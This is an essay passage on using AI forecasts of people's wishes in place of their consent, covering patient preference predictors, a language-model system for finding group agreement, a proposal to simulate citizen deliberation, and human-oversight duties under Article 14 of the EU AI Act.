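In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues also cite the interview study by Park and colleagues. They write that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most relatives achieve. However, the 85% is adjusted for people's own inconsistency, unlike the figures for relatives. Raw agreement was closer to 70%, on questions that had little to do with medical treatment.

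### What the critics of the P4 object to

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who went on to help build the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding her reasons, and that a language model lacks this understanding. Earp and colleagues replied that if a grandfather has said he wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can respect that wish without knowing his reasons.

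This is a good reply when Grandpa has actually said so, because his family is then following a decision he made. When a P4 infers the same wish from the tone of his emails, there is no such decision to follow, and whether the inference is good enough depends much more on getting his reasons right.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a related dilemma. If the patient left relevant evidence about her wishes, her family and doctors can use it without a P4. If she didn't, the P4 has nothing relevant to learn from. This is a little too simple, because a hundred emails might each contain a weak clue, and a model could combine them better than a tired relative. But in many cases the model would only need to search the emails. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that finds an old message in which a man says he would never want to live like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate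 after a stroke. Once his family has read that message, the model's prediction may add little.

When a patient has lost the ability to decide, nobody can fully check a prediction of what she would want. If she dies, she can't confirm it, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases, and on people who are about to lose capacity. They accept that this leaves some uncertainty but point out that relatives' guesses are just as hard to check.

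Some critics worry that relatives will feel they need stronger reasons to disagree with a numerical forecast from a computer. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify disagreeing with doctors, and that relatives could decline to see the forecast. They also want hospital policies to keep relatives and medical staff responsible for the final decision. The forecast would then be one more piece of evidence, and nobody would have to claim it was the patient's consent.

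A group developing a patient predictor for resuscitation decisions asked in the BMJ whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor should follow the patient's deeper values. For example, they don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious patient who would have refused it only because of a morbid fear of needles.

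That may be the right way to treat her, but it shows how different a forecast is from consent. If she were awake and competent, her doctors would normally have to accept her refusal, however bad her reason. On this view, an accurate forecast of the same refusal doesn't bind them. A person's actual answer has authority partly because they gave it, while a forecast should influence the decision only insofar as it reflects their values.

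Unlike these patients, the research lead can tell her group what she thinks. The patient's predictor is for cases where there is no better way to find out, while hers saves time, so the medical arguments give less support to using forecasts in place of her consent. On the other hand, she can set the predictor's limits, check its work and change her mind about using it, which an unconscious patient cannot do.

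### Forecasting what a group would endorse

Committees and whole societies also make decisions, and here a predictor has to combine the views of people who disagree. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system that writes statements for a group to endorse. They used nearly 3,000 questions about British politics, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Altogether, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups, usually of four or five. The final system worked like this:

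1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible statements.
3. A reward model reads one member's opinion and one draft, and forecasts how much that member would agree. It repeats this for every member and every draft.
4. The system combines the forecasts into a group score for each draft and chooses the draft with the highest score.
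5. The members rate the chosen statement from 1 to 7 for agreement and quality, alongside statements from other sources.

The forecasts are personal, but each relies on only one paragraph of the person's writing. To combine them, Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics. If u₁ to uₙ are the forecasts for n members, the group score is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

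where α says how much extra weight to give the least satisfied members. With α = 0, W is the ordinary average. As α increases, W approaches the lowest forecast in the group. (At exactly α = 1, the formula doesn't work and a geometric mean takes its place.)

Suppose the forecasts for one draft are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2, and those for another are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first draft has the higher average (5.2 against 4.8), but the second has the higher minimum. Even if every forecast is perfect, someone has to decide whether to please four people at the expense of the fifth. But in the experiment, the choice of formula for combining forecasts made no reliable difference to people's ratings.

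Groups preferred the chosen statements more than 70% of the time over statements from models that had only been prompted. In another test, participants compared three of the system's statements with opinions written by three other members. They liked the best statement more than the best opinion 65% of the time, or about 60% on topics unlike those in training. This was a fairly easy comparison for the system to win, because the members were stating their own views and weren't trying to find a consensus.

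The individual forecasts explain only part of this success. Fine-tuning the model that wrote the drafts improved agreement more than using forecasts to choose between its drafts did (coefficients of 0.40 and 0.12 in the same kind of analysis). Still, the statements reflected the particular group. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the process, those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did, though they rated the quality of the writing about the same.

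In about half of the rounds, the members started on different sides of the question. The system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of these divided rounds, which is impressive given how little information it had. In the other 59.2%, none of its statements had everyone's agreement, so adopting the one with the best forecast without a final vote would have attributed agreement to at least one person who didn't give it.

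Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present a statement selected by predicted approval as unanimous, or use it to justify an unwarranted decision. In their experiment, the forecasts were used only to choose which drafts people saw, and people then judged those drafts themselves. This saved the group's members from reading all 16 drafts but left the decision to them.

### Simulating a public debate

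Jan Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, suggested replacing more of the process. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), he considers how AI systems should answer questions that depend on values. His current examples are requests for racist jokes and questions about abortion, but he expects AI to become involved in much bigger decisions, such as which research to pursue or whether a drug is safe enough to approve. He presents the proposal as his own idea, not as company policy.

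One respected way to answer such questions is to bring together a small, representative group of citizens, give them time to learn about the subject, and let them discuss it until they reach a conclusion. Nobody could do this for every difficult question people ask a chatbot. Leike proposes recording real deliberations and training language models on them. The models could then simulate how a representative group would discuss a new question, and AI systems could follow the simulated group's conclusion.

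His subtitle connects this with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. The target is therefore a whole society's considered answer. A simulation could also repeat the same debate many times with different speakers or a different order of arguments. If the conclusion kept changing, there would be good reason not to rely on it.

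These forecasts would be much harder to make than those in Bakker's experiment, where every member had just written an opinion on the question. Simulating a debate requires predicting what people would think about a new subject and then how they would influence each other. If the models pull everyone towards a typical view, as digital twins tend to, they might produce a consensus that real people wouldn't reach. Regular debates among real citizens on a random sample of the questions would help detect this.

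The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali object to using language models in formal democratic decisions, for reasons that would apply even if the models' predictions were accurate. They argue that language models shouldn't replace the parts of the democratic process that are valuable in themselves, and not only for the decisions they produce. They also think models shouldn't replace the fair and transparent procedures that societies need to settle conflicts when people have unequal power and disagree deeply.

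For example, if a polling company could forecast every election perfectly, cancelling the vote would save a lot of money and give the same winner. But voters would no longer have chosen the government, and the losers would have to take the company's word that they had lost. In an ordinary election, the losers can check the count, and they have had a chance to change people's minds during the campaign.

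The best reply to this objection is that most of the questions Leike has in mind aren't currently decided by a vote. A chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks about abortion, and at present a company's employees largely determine how. A simulated debate based on what real citizens said could be an improvement on this. The public could also authorise the arrangement through its elected representatives, who could limit it to certain questions and overrule its conclusions.

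This reply works for a chatbot's manners, and probably for many everyday questions of content. It is much less convincing for approving drugs, where officials already answer to the public for their decisions. A company could also use the simulation to claim public support for what it already wanted to do, since it would choose the model, the training data and the wording of the questions.

Lazar and Manuali still think language models could strengthen the informal public debate through which citizens form opinions and hold leaders to account. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes one possible use. Existing online platforms can group thousands of participants by how they vote on short statements, but make little use of the reasons people give. Language models could process the written contributions too, leaving the participants to decide what to do about them.

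### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

For some AI systems, the law limits how far a forecast can replace a person. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing people's credit and marking exams. An AI research group's experiment plans wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

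The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. The oversight measures should be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

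Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

A predictor can't be the overseer, because Article 14 gives that job to "natural persons", meaning human beings. But the Article doesn't generally require a human to approve every output. Suppose an employer uses forecasts of a recruiter's verdicts to sort 2,000 job applications, and she reads only 40 of them. This might still comply if she knows how often the forecasts are wrong, checks a random sample, can open and reverse any decision, and has the time and authority to do so. If the employer simply recorded the other 1,960 forecasts as her decisions, it would be very hard to call that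 human oversight. The predictor would also be part of the system she is supposed to oversee, so its agreement with the rest of the system couldn't count as her check. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has decided how much real involvement is enough.

The rule is stricter for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Where the rule applies, one person's confirmation and an accurate prediction of a second person's would not be enough.
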